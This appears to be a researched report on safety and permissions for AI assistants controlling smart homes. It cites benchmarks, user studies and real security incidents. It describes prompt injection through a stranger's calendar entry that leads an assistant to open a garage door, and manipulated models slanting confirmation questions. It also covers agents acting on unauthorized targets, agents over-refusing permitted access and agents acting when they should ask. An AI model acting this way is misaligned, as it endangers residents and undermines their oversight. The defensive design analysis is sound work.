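The 89% applies to commands that were meant to look dangerous, and real mistakes are subtler. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, an earlier version of the checker missed 17%, or about nine. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Neither article reports tests on doors or ovens, and no checker can account for Paul being on a ladder unless it receives that information. The checker is also a language model, so it can't replace fixed rules for the garage, but it would be a good replacement for questions that people approve without reading.

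Software could also predict the person's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this with 205 people in the United States in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). On a website, each participant trained an imaginary assistant by deciding 20 times whether it could share certain data with a tool. The possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never". In five of the 20 cases, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

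The researchers then built a program that predicts a person's decisions. It gives a language model the person's earlier answers, along with recommendations based on people who answered similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers and 77.7% with answers about one to four tasks. When the program made only the predictions it was most confident about, it was right 94.4% of the time, but these covered only 25.9% of the requests, so the user would still have to answer about three out of four.

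Of the eight subject areas, the program was least accurate on the smart home, at 80.1%. It tended to be too restrictive there, refusing nearly a quarter of the access that people would have allowed.

A bigger limitation is that Wu and colleagues trained and tested the program only on "always" and "never" answers. In about half of the smart-home answers, people instead wanted the assistant to ask again. The program can therefore predict people's firm decisions, but not when they would like to be asked.

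The study also covers only access to data, and the paper says actions need separate treatment. Even the confident predictions were wrong about one time in 18. That error rate is acceptable for sharing a guest's taste in music but far too high for unlocking a door. A program that learns from Nora's answers will also learn her bad habits, so if she approves everything without reading it, the program will predict that she approves of everything.

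A more encouraging result about human judgement came from asking participants which data a task required. They refused to share data 62.5% of the time when they had correctly judged it unnecessary, but shared it about 78% of the time when they had wrongly thought it necessary. People seem to catch mistakes fairly well if they know what to expect before they are asked, which is another argument for showing Nora a plan.

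### How often models get a request wrong

The rule also needs a value for p. Tests in simulated homes give a rough estimate, but their results go out of date quickly.

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models requests that were sometimes impossible because the device didn't exist or lacked the function. An assistant should point this out, but a bad one may operate some other device instead, which matters if the request was about a lock. Of the 97 requests that covered several devices and were impossible in every part, OpenAI's GPT-4o handled none entirely correctly without worked examples in its prompt, and 61.86% with them.

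Newer models do better on requests that mix possible and impossible instructions, the hardest group in HomeBench. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, October 2026) used 250 of these requests. GPT-5 mini scored 86.2%, and a Grok 4 model reached 89.9% with an optimized prompt. In 2025, GPT-4o had scored 28% on this group, or 79% with examples.

These scores, called F1, give credit for partly correct answers, so they make the models look more reliable than they are. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 score of 85.57% with examples but carried out only 38.49% of the mixed requests without a mistake. Some of the improvement seems to come from how the researchers ran the new test. Both tests included DeepSeek-R1, and its score without examples rose from 23% to 79%.

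Ordinary software such as Hewitt's gatekeeper can catch many impossible requests. Zhou describes Trail, a system that lets a model choose only from the home's actual devices and functions, and declines an instruction when its confidence is low.

Ambiguous requests are harder. *SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, includes 150 of them among its 1,100 tasks. One is "The room is too dark." Another is "Use the oven to heat up my lunch", where the assistant should find out how long to heat it. The paper tested 13 models in two ways. In one, the model received a description of the whole home and had to respond in one step. In the other, it could look up devices and their current state before it acted or asked.

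The table shows four of the models. Its last two columns count mistakes across all the tasks in the one-step test.

| Model | Ambiguous requests handled, one step | Ambiguous requests handled, with tools | Acted when it should have asked | Asked when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% | 32 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% | 46 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% | 25 | 60 |
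| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.3% | 85.3% | 26 | 85 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too quick to act, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 asked too many questions. A household would notice unnecessary questions within a day but might not notice hasty actions until something went wrong. Looking things up greatly helped all four models, but Gemini's success on ambiguous requests still fell from 98.7% in the smallest homes to 83.3% in the largest, which had 135 devices.

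Even with simple, explicit commands, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 6% of the time when it used tools. That is sixty times the rate of one in a thousand used in the rule for Nora. But benchmark failures are often harmless. In one, a model left out a required setting for a water heater, so the simulator rejected the command and nothing happened. The benchmark also includes garbled speech and people who correct themselves halfway through a sentence, and newer models have probably improved. For a request as vague as "get the house ready", a failure rate of one in a hundred seems a safer guess than one in a thousand.

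The models did worst at setting up routines that run later, where the best result of any model was 70.7%. A wrong routine also repeats its mistake. One that wastes $2 of heating a night will waste $200 if nobody notices for a hundred nights. The assistant should therefore ask once when it creates a routine, even if each night's action would be too trivial to ask about.

### Clarifying a request and authorizing an action

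An assistant may ask a question to clarify a request ("How long should I heat your lunch?") or to get authorization for an action ("Start the oven while nobody is home?"). A clear request can still need authorization, as when a voice in the kitchen says "unlock the front door." If Nora says the room is too dark, the assistant can try a lamp without asking, even though her request is vague.

*SMH-Bench* tests only whether models clarify requests well. It uses GPT-5 to judge the models' questions, with instructions to fail any question about a request that was already clear. An assistant that asked "Are you sure?" before unlocking the front door would probably lose marks. A developer who trained a model to do well on this benchmark could end up with one that asks excellent questions about unclear requests, even minor ones, but doesn't ask for confirmation before risky actions.

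Coding agents show why the two kinds of question need separate treatment. Anthropic describes a case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user had never identified that job and it could have belonged to somebody else.

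In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent to the action. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. "Get the house ready" doesn't authorize opening the garage either, unless Nora has said in advance that it does.

A manipulated model can also ask a clarifying question that has no safe answer. After reading a stranger's message, it might ask Nora, "Should the courier use the garage or the front door?", and either answer would let the stranger in. The platform should therefore use her answer only to complete the plan, and should still check the resulting action. To avoid asking her twice, it can accept an exact command from her unlocked phone, such as "open the garage door", as sufficient authorization.

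### What the question should say

The model can word a clarifying question, because a bad one usually just wastes time. It shouldn't word a confirmation. "Shall I finish getting the house ready?" might refer to a lamp or the garage door, and a manipulated model would have every opportunity to choose the friendlier wording. Ordinary software can build the question from the command itself:

> Open the garage door now? It will stay open until someone closes it. Nobody is home. The assistant requested this after reading a calendar entry from an unknown sender.

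This states the device, the action, how long the effect lasts and where the request came from. The source of the request is the most useful item here, because Nora knows she didn't ask for the door to open. To provide it, the platform has to track sources, as CaMeL does. If the platform can't tell which text led to a request, it can at least list the outside material the assistant had just read.

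Anthropic takes a similar precaution with its checker, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could argue that an action was safe because the user had already approved it. The same argument can persuade people. The question should also leave out text written by strangers, since anyone can send a calendar entry titled "Approved by Paul".

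Some commands sound harmless because the damage comes from another routine that they trigger. Suppose Paul has a routine that opens the garage door when Nora is marked as home. The prompt "Mark Nora as home?" gives her no reason to hesitate. The platform stores Paul's routine, so it can look it up and add "This will also open the garage door" to the prompt.

Nora's approval should cover only the command on the screen. The platform can issue a grant that works once and expires after a minute.

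Precise wording won't be enough if the question looks like many others. The testers in the coding experiment saw the dangerous command in the request, and 86% still approved it. Questions about doors should therefore be rare and look different from other questions.

### PINs, second devices, countdowns and undo

A spoken PIN is convenient when Nora is cooking and her phone is upstairs, and three random guesses at a four-digit PIN would succeed only 0.03% of the time. But anyone in the kitchen can overhear the PIN and use it later. The smart speaker also turns speech into text for the model, and a manipulated model could repeat the PIN, so ordinary software should remove it before the text reaches the model. Even a correct PIN is evidence only of who is speaking. Nora could recite hers in reply to a vague question without understanding what she was approving.

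With a second device, someone makes the request at the kitchen speaker and Nora approves it on her phone, where she can see the details. The guest then can't approve their own request. The approval should require her face or fingerprint, because an assistant that can operate other apps on the phone might be able to press an ordinary "Approve" button itself. The household can decide whether Paul may approve in her place. If Nora needs a minute to fetch the phone, c rises to $0.30 and the threshold rises from $100 to $600, so this method is best kept for doors and similar risks.

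A countdown, such as "Heating the guest room in 30 seconds. Cancel?", treats silence as approval. Nora doesn't have to respond, so it takes less of her attention than a question, but she is also more likely to miss it. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is wrong, and that a countdown takes one cent's worth of her attention and lets her catch 20% of wrong actions. The countdown is then worthwhile when a wrong action would cost her more than $50. A question that takes five cents' worth of attention and lets her catch half of wrong actions is better when the loss would exceed about $133.

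A countdown fails if nobody is looking. A stranger's message could start one while the whole family is asleep and almost certain not to notice. The platform should use countdowns only when someone is actively using the phone or is in the room. Otherwise, it should ask and wait for an answer.

An undo button can limit the harm from a mistake after the assistant has acted. If the assistant sets the hall to 24 degrees when Nora wanted 20, a notification with an undo button lets her correct it after wasting only a little gas. Software should record the old setting before the change, such as 17 degrees on a schedule, because the model may not retain it. Claude Code applies the same principle to files. It can edit those inside the user's project without a check, since the user can review the changes with software that keeps earlier versions. In a house, undo works well for heating and lights, but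 it can't recall a camera clip that the assistant has already sent to a stranger.

### Matching the check to the risk

In November 2026, Zhou proposed arranging a home's actions in five levels, from ordinary queries to high-risk alerts. Low-risk actions could run automatically, and actions would need stronger confirmation the closer they come to physical safety or private data. The framework is based on a review of other people's systems, and nobody has tested it in a home. It also does not specify which check belongs to which level. The second column of the table lists suggested checks that fit the asking rule.

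| Zhou's level, from lowest to highest | Suitable check | Where the level can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | None | "Is anyone home?" is also a query |
| Routine controls, such as lights and air conditioning | None, but with undo | Turning the heating off in a hard frost |
| Camera analysis | A question that names the camera and who will see the result | A parent who checks the driveway every day needs a lasting permission |
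| Door locks | Approval on an unlocked phone | Locking is usually harmless, unless the guest is outside |
| High-risk alerts | A short countdown, then the alert goes out | Waiting for approval could delay help |

The top level, which needs the most approval, is the oddest because it includes alerts. If a sensor detects that Nora's mother has fallen, requiring strong confirmation would be a mistake, because someone lying on the floor may not be able to answer. It would also conflict with Zhou's aim of minimizing missed events and delays in systems that watch over people. "Calling Paul in 20 seconds unless you cancel" is better, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fall.

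Five levels are few enough for a family to understand, and a platform could ship them as defaults. But they rank actions mainly by the harm they can do and ignore the chance that a particular request is wrong. If the assistant tries to turn the heating down after reading a stranger's message, the platform should treat the request as a level or two higher and ask first. It should carry out the same command without asking when Nora types it into her own phone.

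## Whose instructions count in a shared home?

When Nora types a command into her own phone, there is little doubt about who wants it, but the result may affect other people. Suppose Paul tells the kitchen speaker to turn the guest room down to 16 degrees. "The user" could be Paul, who gave the command; Nora, whose account the speaker uses; the guest, who has to sleep in the cold; or, if the family rents, the landlord, who may own the thermostat.

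Home devices often recognise only one of the people who use them. Jang, Chhabra and Prasad (2017) observed in *Enabling Multi-user Controls in Smart Home Devices* that one family member often buys a device and links it to their own account, although the whole household uses it. Most devices at the time gave everyone else either complete access or none.

### The oven, the door code and the heating

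Nora's daughter asks the kitchen speaker to heat the oven to 200 degrees. Her request is clear, so a clarifying question won't help. Refusing is safe, but it would stop her when she is baking with Paul.

*Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) describes an app with two gentler options. Supervisory access control lets someone use a restricted device while an authorized person is nearby. Reactive access control sends the request to a more privileged person's phone for approval. Supervision suits the oven better, because Nora can't see from the office whether there is a plastic tray in it. But the app used phones to work out who was nearby, so Paul's phone on the charger would count as an adult in the kitchen. Turning the oven off shouldn't require an adult, because a seven-year-old who smells smoke should be able to do it.

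The guest asks for the door code. If the assistant reads out Nora's own code, the guest and anyone who overhears can use it until she changes it. The guest's presence in the kitchen is evidence that somebody let them in once, but people also let in plumbers without meaning to give them a code. It would be better for an adult to approve a separate code that expires on Sunday, which the assistant then sends to the guest's phone. Nora and Paul may not agree about every guest, so a reasonable default would let either of them issue a short-lived code and show the other that it exists.

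The heating is harder because both adults are entitled to change it. Paul wants 18 degrees and Nora wants 21. An ordinary thermostat keeps whichever setting was entered last, which works tolerably because they have to walk to the wall to change it and will probably meet there. If each adult has an assistant that keeps restoring their preferred temperature, the assistants could change the setting back and forth all evening without either adult noticing.

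An assistant has no good way to decide who is right about 18 degrees. It can tell Nora that Paul chose 18 twenty minutes ago and ask whether she still wants to change it. Zeng and Roesner suggest a similar "Are you sure?" prompt, with a reason, when someone controls a device in another person's bedroom or remotely changes something that affects people at home. The couple could also agree on a range in advance. Whoever is at home should probably have the stronger say within that range, since Nora can't feel the cold from her office.

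### What families did with the controls

Between October 2018 and January 2019, Zeng and Roesner tested their app with 19 active participants in seven households near Seattle, for about a month in each. The app gave each person a role (admin, child or guest) and could also restrict remote control. In the first interviews, participants said they wanted several restrictions, mostly for children, visitors and a nanny.

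Most households tried the controls for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive settings. Only one household, a group of three roommates, kept any restrictions. Each roommate had sole control of the lights in her own bedroom, and nobody tried to switch anyone else's.

The most common reason for not using restrictions was trust. Restrictions also got in the way, because people wanted to turn off forgotten lights from elsewhere more often than they wanted to stop each other. One woman wanted her nanny to control devices only while she was in the house. The researchers added that option, but the woman never set up the app for the nanny because it was too much effort. She did give her husband a child's role after he accidentally paired some devices several times.

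These households were cooperative and keen on technology, and many of their devices were lights, so the study can't show that families with connected ovens need no restrictions. It is better evidence that few families will maintain detailed settings, even when they have asked for them, so the defaults will matter most.

The person who sets up a home also has a lot of influence over everyone else in it. According to Zeng and Roesner, *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) found that more technically skilled residents had more access to devices, had more information about what other people were doing, and could restrict what others used. *We Just Use What They Give Us* calls those who introduce new functions "pilot" users and the rest "passenger" users. Its survey and interviews suggest that this division is common and that homes come to reflect their pilots' values.

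An AI assistant could widen this gap. If Nora decides what "get the house ready" means, her 20 degrees becomes the normal temperature, and Paul may not know where to change it. But an assistant that understands ordinary speech could also help passengers by letting them ask why the hall is warm without learning to use Nora's app.

### Does an Admin's agent give everyone an Admin's access?

Google Home has two main roles. An Admin can add and remove people and devices, share devices with outside services, and see the home's history. A Member gets basic controls, including live camera views. An Admin can also give a Member the "Activity" permission, which covers camera, lock and presence history, or the "Settings" permission, which covers all device controls and the household's automations.

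Google made the Member role generally available in 2025, after a preview that began in December 2024, according to CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* (2025). Children under 13 can join as Members, with both extra permissions off by default. They can turn lights on and off, play music and unlock the front door. The roles therefore limit who can manage the home and see its history more than they limit physical risk.

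Suppose Nora, an Admin, connects Claude through Home MCP and leaves it open on a kitchen tablet. The setup Constantin describes includes the owner's consent but no step to identify whoever later talks to the agent. Unless the agent adds its own check, anyone at the tablet can use Nora's access to every device and to the event history.

| Person | In the Google Home app | Through Nora's agent, without a check on who is asking |
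|---|---|---|
| Paul, if he is a Member without Activity | Basic controls and live cameras, but no history | Every device, plus event and camera history |
| The daughter, with a child's account | Basic controls, including unlocking the front door | The same as Paul, but no unlocking |
| The guest, without an account | Nothing | The same as Paul, but no unlocking |

Google's ban on unlocking doors applies to Paul through the agent as well. Oddly, the ban also stops the daughter from asking the agent to unlock the door, which she can unlock herself.

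None of them becomes a full Admin, because reading and controlling devices doesn't include adding people or deleting the home. But the guest can ask when Nora usually gets home, and the agent can look it up using access the guest doesn't have. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it can happen without a malicious calendar entry.

Google partly addresses this question with voice recognition. It lets household managers limit searches of video history to people whose voices it recognises, or open them to guests and children. In an early test of its Gemini features, a household could give access to everyone or only to people with a recognised voice, according to Android Central's *Google Home kicks off a Gemini-backed 'Voice Assistant' test for Android*.

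An outside agent should be able to do only what both Nora and the person speaking are allowed to do. Google already applies a similar rule when a phone app creates automations, limiting it to the access that the app and its user share. If the agent can't tell who is speaking, it should treat them as a guest. The tablet or smart speaker should identify the person, because a manipulated model could report the wrong identity.

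A home manager can already grant or revoke a linked app's access by household member and by device type (Google, *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app*). Managers can also change permissions that other managers set up (Google, *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices*). If Paul were a manager too, he could revoke access for an app of Nora's that kept undoing his heating settings.

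A restriction set in an app may not apply to commands given through a smart speaker. One participant in Zeng and Roesner's study realised that her Amazon Echo bypassed the app's restrictions completely. She found this useful because her mother-in-law could control the home without installing anything, but she also wanted the Echo to recognise her youngest son, who could use it without a phone.

### A voice in the kitchen

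A smart speaker has to determine whether anyone was talking to it before it can decide whether the daughter may use the oven. Its microphone also picks up people talking to each other or to themselves, and voices from the television.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with PromptShield Home, a pilot of 19 scenarios they recorded themselves. Seven contained speech not addressed to the assistant, three had commands from a television or screen, and only two had clear, genuine commands. Most of the rest involved possible health emergencies, such as a real fall and a yoga pose that resembled one. Two scenarios were still images that tested whether a model could recognise an empty room, so the results for actions come from the other 17, which were video clips. In 14 of those, the assistant should not have acted on its own.

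A model given the video, alone or with a short description, acted wrongly in at most one of the 14 cases. When it was also given a transcript of the speech, it acted wrongly in four, because the transcripts contained errors.

Only three of the 17 clips called for action, so a program that never did anything would have scored 82%. The most accurate set-up matched that score by blocking everything, including the alert for the real fall. Another model, which processed the sound directly, mostly asked the user, but it changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers repeated one version of the test. Only one set-up based on AI models completed any of the genuine actions. It used another model to choose between two models' decisions, and it got one of the three actions right and acted wrongly on one of the other 14 clips. Conventional detectors, which react to cues such as a wake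 word, would have acted on all 17 clips, catching the real fall but also making all 14 mistakes.

A single clip changes accuracy by about six percentage points, so these figures are too coarse to rank the models, and larger models might do better. Only one scenario involved residents who wanted different things. A model could pass the whole test and still heat the oven for a seven-year-old, because her request would be genuine and clearly addressed to it.

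In 2019, the Light Commands research showed that voice assistants could accept commands that nobody had spoken, so a command may not come from anyone in the room.

Voice recognition compares a sound with the voices people have enrolled. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* describes it mainly as a way to personalise calendars, commutes and entertainment. When someone without a voice profile asks for music, the assistant uses the default service of the first person who set up Voice Match. That is fine for music, but it would be dangerous to let an unrecognised speaker open a lock with that person's permissions.

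A voice match makes it more likely that Nora is speaking, but it can't establish that she is in the room, because a recording or an AI imitation might also match. It also can't establish that she was talking to the assistant, that nobody was pressuring her, or that she has any right to turn off the guest's heater. A failed match is weak evidence that the speaker is a stranger, since Nora may have a cold.

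Voice recognition is therefore safer for removing authority than for granting it. If the speaker recognises the daughter, the platform can block the oven. If it recognises Nora, it can read out her calendar, but it should still send a question about the front door to her phone, which gives much better evidence of who is answering. Google's filter for sensitive topics works similarly. It always applies to children whose voices the assistant recognises, and to guests by default, so a child it fails to recognise still gets filtered answers unless somebody has turned the filter off for guests.

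### When the person with valid access is the danger

Identity checks do not protect Nora if Paul himself wants to frighten her. He could turn off the heating from work in January, switch on the bedroom lights at three in the morning, or use the cameras to see when she leaves. Each command would come from the right account with a valid token. A prompt injection filter would find nothing because nobody manipulated the assistant, and Paul could simply approve any confirmation request sent to his phone.

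Zeng and Roesner cite earlier research on domestic abuse in which abusers harassed their victims by remote control and passed it off as automatic behaviour. An AI assistant would make this excuse more believable, because assistants do make mistakes. It could also make spying much easier. One of Google's examples for Home MCP is a parent asking what the children did when they got home. Someone who asked the same question about a partner every day would get a surveillance report without having to watch any footage.

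Zeng and Roesner didn't design their app for abusive homes and acknowledge that it wouldn't adequately protect people in them. An Admin role that lets a parent keep a child away from the oven can also let an abuser deny a partner control of the house, and the platform may receive the same command in both cases.

A few limits could apply to everybody, including Admins. The platform could block remote commands that take the heating below 15 degrees while someone is at home, and no assistant should be able to view a bedroom camera without a visible sign in the room. Some owners will object to having their commands blocked, sometimes with good reason, such as a leaking boiler. They could still turn the boiler off by hand or ask someone at home to do it.

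### Notices, manual controls and removing access

Nora can't object to a change if she doesn't know who made it. Zeng and Roesner's app sent a notice when a device changed and named the person responsible when it could. Fourteen participants left all the notices on, and some liked the confirmation that people and automations were behaving as expected. Others found them annoying. One household, already alerted to visitors by its dogs, got four notices every time someone came through the front door.

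The app couldn't determine from SmartThings which automation had changed a device, so some notices read only "Triggered by an automation or manually". With only that notice, it would be hard to disprove an abuser's claim that a faulty routine was to blame.

Notices can also be used for surveillance. A system that notifies Nora when Paul turns off the heating from work may also notify Paul when she opens the front door at two in the morning. No participant reported a loss of privacy, but none of them had an obvious reason to fear the others. It would be safer to tell the people at home about remote commands and camera viewing than to tell an absent person about every movement in the house. Google can keep thermostat history for up to two years, which might help Nora document a pattern of abuse but might also help Paul work out her routine.

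A wall switch or a thermostat dial gives the guest some control without an account. Zeng and Roesner suggest that platforms could extend this by giving basic control to anyone nearby. Manual changes have to last for this to work. If Nora turns the heating up at the wall and Paul's assistant turns it down a minute later, the dial hasn't helped her. The platform could stop remote commands from overriding a manual setting for two hours, but it should still let people turn off anything dangerous. Otherwise Nora couldn't remotely switch off a heater that the guest had turned on by hand before going out. Manual control is also available to anyone standing next to the dial, including a small child or an abuser who is at home.

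Removing someone's access is the most delicate of these measures. On Google Home, Admins can remove other people, including each other, so if Nora and Paul are both Admins and they separate, whoever acts first can shut the other out. Google notifies the person removed, which is fair to a roommate but could provoke a violent partner at the most dangerous moment. Silent removal would not alert that partner, but it would also help an abuser lock a victim out.

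Leaving quietly is also hard. If Nora removes herself, Paul loses access to the thermostats, alarms, locks and cameras that she set up, and he will probably notice. Nora would likewise lose access to any that Paul set up if he left. Removing a person who moved an older Nest account to Google may also permanently delete video history and thermostat settings, so she should first save anything she might need as evidence.

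Even then, Paul might still have the password for the thermostat maker's service, a key to the car, a door code, or an agent with its own token. A platform could list everything a person can still use and let Nora choose when to revoke it all. But Paul could use the same list to see what access she still has, so each adult should be able to see and cancel their own links without telling the other. Google Home already lets members manage their own presence settings, so Nora could stop sharing whether she is at home before she changes anything else. If she fears violence, a domestic abuse service can help her plan the rest, because suddenly changing the locks may be more dangerous than waiting.

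## How far can damage spread, and what contains it?

If Nora revokes an old app's access but misses one of its tokens, the possible harm depends on what that token can control. She can deal with it next week if it only switches lamps, but she needs to find it tonight if it also opens the garage.

The blast radius of a component is the harm it can cause before anyone stops it, if someone compromises it or it makes a mistake. To estimate it, Nora would list everything the component controls, add whatever those devices and programs can set off in turn, and repeat until the list stops growing. Then she would total the losses, counting each one once.

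### What one stolen token can cost

| Device | What could happen | Illustrative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | They stay on for a few nights | $1 |
| Thermostat | It heats an empty house for a week | $50 |
| Oven | It damages the kitchen | $2,000 |
| Garage door | Thieves take the bicycles, the tools and everything else | $5,000 |
| Car | Thieves empty it and damage it | $3,000 |

The thermostat's figure leaves out frozen pipes.

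If one token covers all five devices, whoever steals it can cause losses of up to $10,051. If each device has its own token, a thief who steals one can cause losses of at most $5,000, the figure for the garage.

Separate tokens make it very unlikely that the family will lose everything at once, and most families could cope with a $2,000 kitchen repair much more easily than with a $10,000 loss. They don't lower the average loss, though. If thieves have a 1% chance of getting any given token in a year, the expected loss is $100.51 a year whether Nora has one token or five. Separate tokens also help only if they are kept in different places. If all five are in one file on Nora's laptop, a thief who copies the file can still cause $10,051 of losses.

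The orchestrator is a similar weak point. Even if it uses a separate token for each device, it can use all five, so someone who manipulates it can still cause $10,051 of losses. Granting it access for one task at a time would reduce this. For a task that covers only the lights and the thermostat, the possible loss would be $51.

The $5,000 limit also assumes that no device can operate another. If Nora's car can open the garage through HomeLink, the most damage that can be done through the car is $8,000 instead of $3,000.

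### Four incidents that reached many homes and cars

Damage can usually spread much further from a device maker's server than from anything in one house, because the server sends commands to every customer's devices. Suppose a thermostat maker has 7,000 customers. Someone who takes over its server could remotely waste $50 of heating in every home, or $350,000 in total. A garage door maker's customers have more to lose per home, but a thief has to go to each garage. A gang that steals $5,000 from each of ten homes before the maker notices would take $50,000.

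The table compares four real incidents in which one kind of fault reached many customers.

| Incident | What failed | Known reach | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeslaMate, 2022 | Owners' own servers, which held Tesla tokens | More than 25 cars in 13 countries | Unlocking, driving without a key, location |
| Wyze, 2024 | The match between users and their cameras | About 13,000 users received other people's images | Still images and some recorded video |
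| Subaru, found in 2024 and published in 2025 | The sign-in to an employee website | Nearly any connected Subaru in the US, Canada and Japan | Unlocking, remote start, a year of locations |
| DJI, 2026 | The servers' check of who owns which device | Nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries | Live cameras, microphones, floor plans |

TeslaMate is a free program that Tesla owners run on their own servers to record trips and battery health. It collects the data with a Tesla token, which gave it more access to the car than it needed. In versions before 1.25.1, one default set-up let an attacker obtain that token through TeslaMate's charts, then open the car's doors and start it without a key, according to NIST's *CVE-2022-23126 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws.

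David Colombo, a 19-year-old security specialist in Germany, said he had found a way to remotely control 25 Teslas. One owner let him honk the car's horn remotely (Nicholas and Robertson, 2022, *Teen hacker says he’s found way to remotely control 25 Tesla EVs*). The true number of exposed cars is probably higher. According to SecureWorld (2022), Colombo's first scan found over 300 TeslaMate servers, but he couldn't check how many of the servers were vulnerable because Tesla asked him not to access any more cars.

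TeslaMate's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.25.1, but some owners still left their servers open to the internet. *Thousands Of Tesla EVs Can Be Located In Real Time* (Dnistran, 2025) describes a researcher who found over 1,300 TeslaMate dashboards that anyone could view without a password. Visitors could see where the cars were and change TeslaMate's settings. That is much less dangerous than being able to unlock the doors, but a map of a car's movements shows when its owners are on holiday.

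In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry first tested the company's customer app and found nothing wrong. But faults in the sign-in for Subaru's employee website let him and his colleague Shubham Shah take over an employee's account. Through it, they could search for customers and give themselves access to a customer's car. With a friend's consent, they did this with her car and unlocked it, and she received no notification.

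Curry inferred the fault's reach from what the website could search, and he doesn't give a number of cars. Subaru fixed it about 16 hours after he reported it, and he says nobody exploited it maliciously. No choice of settings in the app would have protected an owner.

Wyze, which makes home cameras, exposed some users' images to other users without being attacked. An outage at its cloud provider disabled its devices for several hours on 16 February 2024. When they all came back at once, the load caused a recently added piece of software to mix up users and cameras, according to Wyze's *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024). Of the roughly 13,000 users who received someone else's images, 1,504 tapped on one. Most only enlarged a still image, but a few saw a recorded video.

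In a forum post, Wyze (2024) said that slightly less than 0.25% of users were affected and that live video was not involved. It removed the faulty software and added another check before users can open a recording.

Sammy Azdoufal found the DJI fault while trying to steer his new robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and found that his credentials also worked for thousands of other people's vacuums, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. Lichtenberg (2026) explains that his token should have proved only that he owned one device. The total is slightly uncertain, because the Popular Science headline gives 7,000 but a social media post in the article gives over 10,000.

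DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* attributes the problem to a fault in how its servers validated access, which also affected some of its power stations. DJI says it discovered the fault itself in late January, before two researchers reported it, and that it found no evidence of misuse. It released updates on 8 and 10 February. The repair was incomplete when TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* came out, but DJI now says the issue is fully resolved. The vacuum already had three security certifications, so a certificate seems to be weak evidence that a maker's servers check ownership properly.

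No home assistant failed in any of these incidents, but an assistant depends on the same tokens and servers. If someone takes over the thermostat maker's server, they can send commands straight to the thermostat in Nora's hall. Those commands don't pass through her home platform, so her rules can't stop them.

An assistant also collects tokens in one place, as TeslaMate did. The company that runs it may hold tokens for millions of homes, and some of its employees may have accounts that can access those tokens. Nora could avoid giving the company her tokens by running the assistant on a computer at home, but then she would have to secure that computer herself, which some TeslaMate users failed to do.

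### Routes through heat, movement and sound

Routines that link devices can increase the damage a thief can do with one device's token. Suppose a thief with only the thermostat's token can do at most $50 of damage directly, but Paul has a routine that opens a ground-floor window when the room gets hotter than 29 degrees. The thief can turn up the heating, wait for the window to open and climb in. If the burglary costs the family $4,000, the thermostat's blast radius is $4,050.

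Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, searched 185 official SmartThings apps for hidden chains that run from one app to another through the physical surroundings. Their system, IoTMon, found 162, of which Ding and Hu rated 37 (23%) as highly risky.

IoTMon used the apps' descriptions, so it found chains that could occur but might not in a particular house. For example, a heater in the kitchen may have no effect on a temperature sensor upstairs. In a 2021 follow-up, *IOTSAFE*, Ding, Hu and Cheng operated the devices in a three-room home and recorded how the sensors responded. They found that 39 of 130 potential interactions (30%) were real.

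Checking the apps' code wouldn't have found all of these effects. The code doesn't show, for example, that a heater affects the temperature (Ozmen et al., 2022). Some effects are also easy to overlook, such as a robot vacuum setting off a motion sensor.

An attacker who controls one device can defeat a safety rule that governs another. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, a household forbids its windows to open while nobody is home, and the platform uses a motion sensor to detect whether anyone is there. If an attacker starts the vacuum, the house appears occupied, and heat can then trigger the window to open. Control of the vacuum, which seems to threaten only the family's privacy, can therefore help a burglar get in.

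Nora could look for these routes by running each device for a while and noting which routines start. That would take most of a weekend, and she would have to repeat it whenever she moved a heater. Some devices are also too dangerous to test this way, so Ding and colleagues' system learns about them from ordinary use. If the problem is a single window, it would be simpler to delete Paul's routine and let people open the window by hand.

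Sound can also carry a command from one device to another. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that Amazon's Echo speakers obeyed voice commands in audio they were playing themselves. Earlier attacks had mostly needed a separate speaker near the target. By combining this flaw with two others, the researchers got an Echo to carry out 99% of commands correctly.

In tests, the Echo controlled the lights in 14 of 15 attempts, changed a linked calendar in eight of nine, and bought something in all five. The tests included lights but not locks or ovens, so the success rate for those is less certain. Spoken confirmations did not help, because the audio that gave the command could also supply the "yes".

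The researchers also tested the attack in three volunteers' homes. In each, they connected a phone to the Echo without anyone noticing and later gave the Echo commands from outside the house. The main obstacle was that people could hear the commands. Everyone in the same room heard them, but nobody more than one room away did. Only one of the 18 Echo owners who answered a survey followed a security routine such as switching off the microphone at night.

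Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity and planned fixes for December 2021, so a current Echo may well resist the original attack. But an Echo that ignores its own voice might still obey another speaker.

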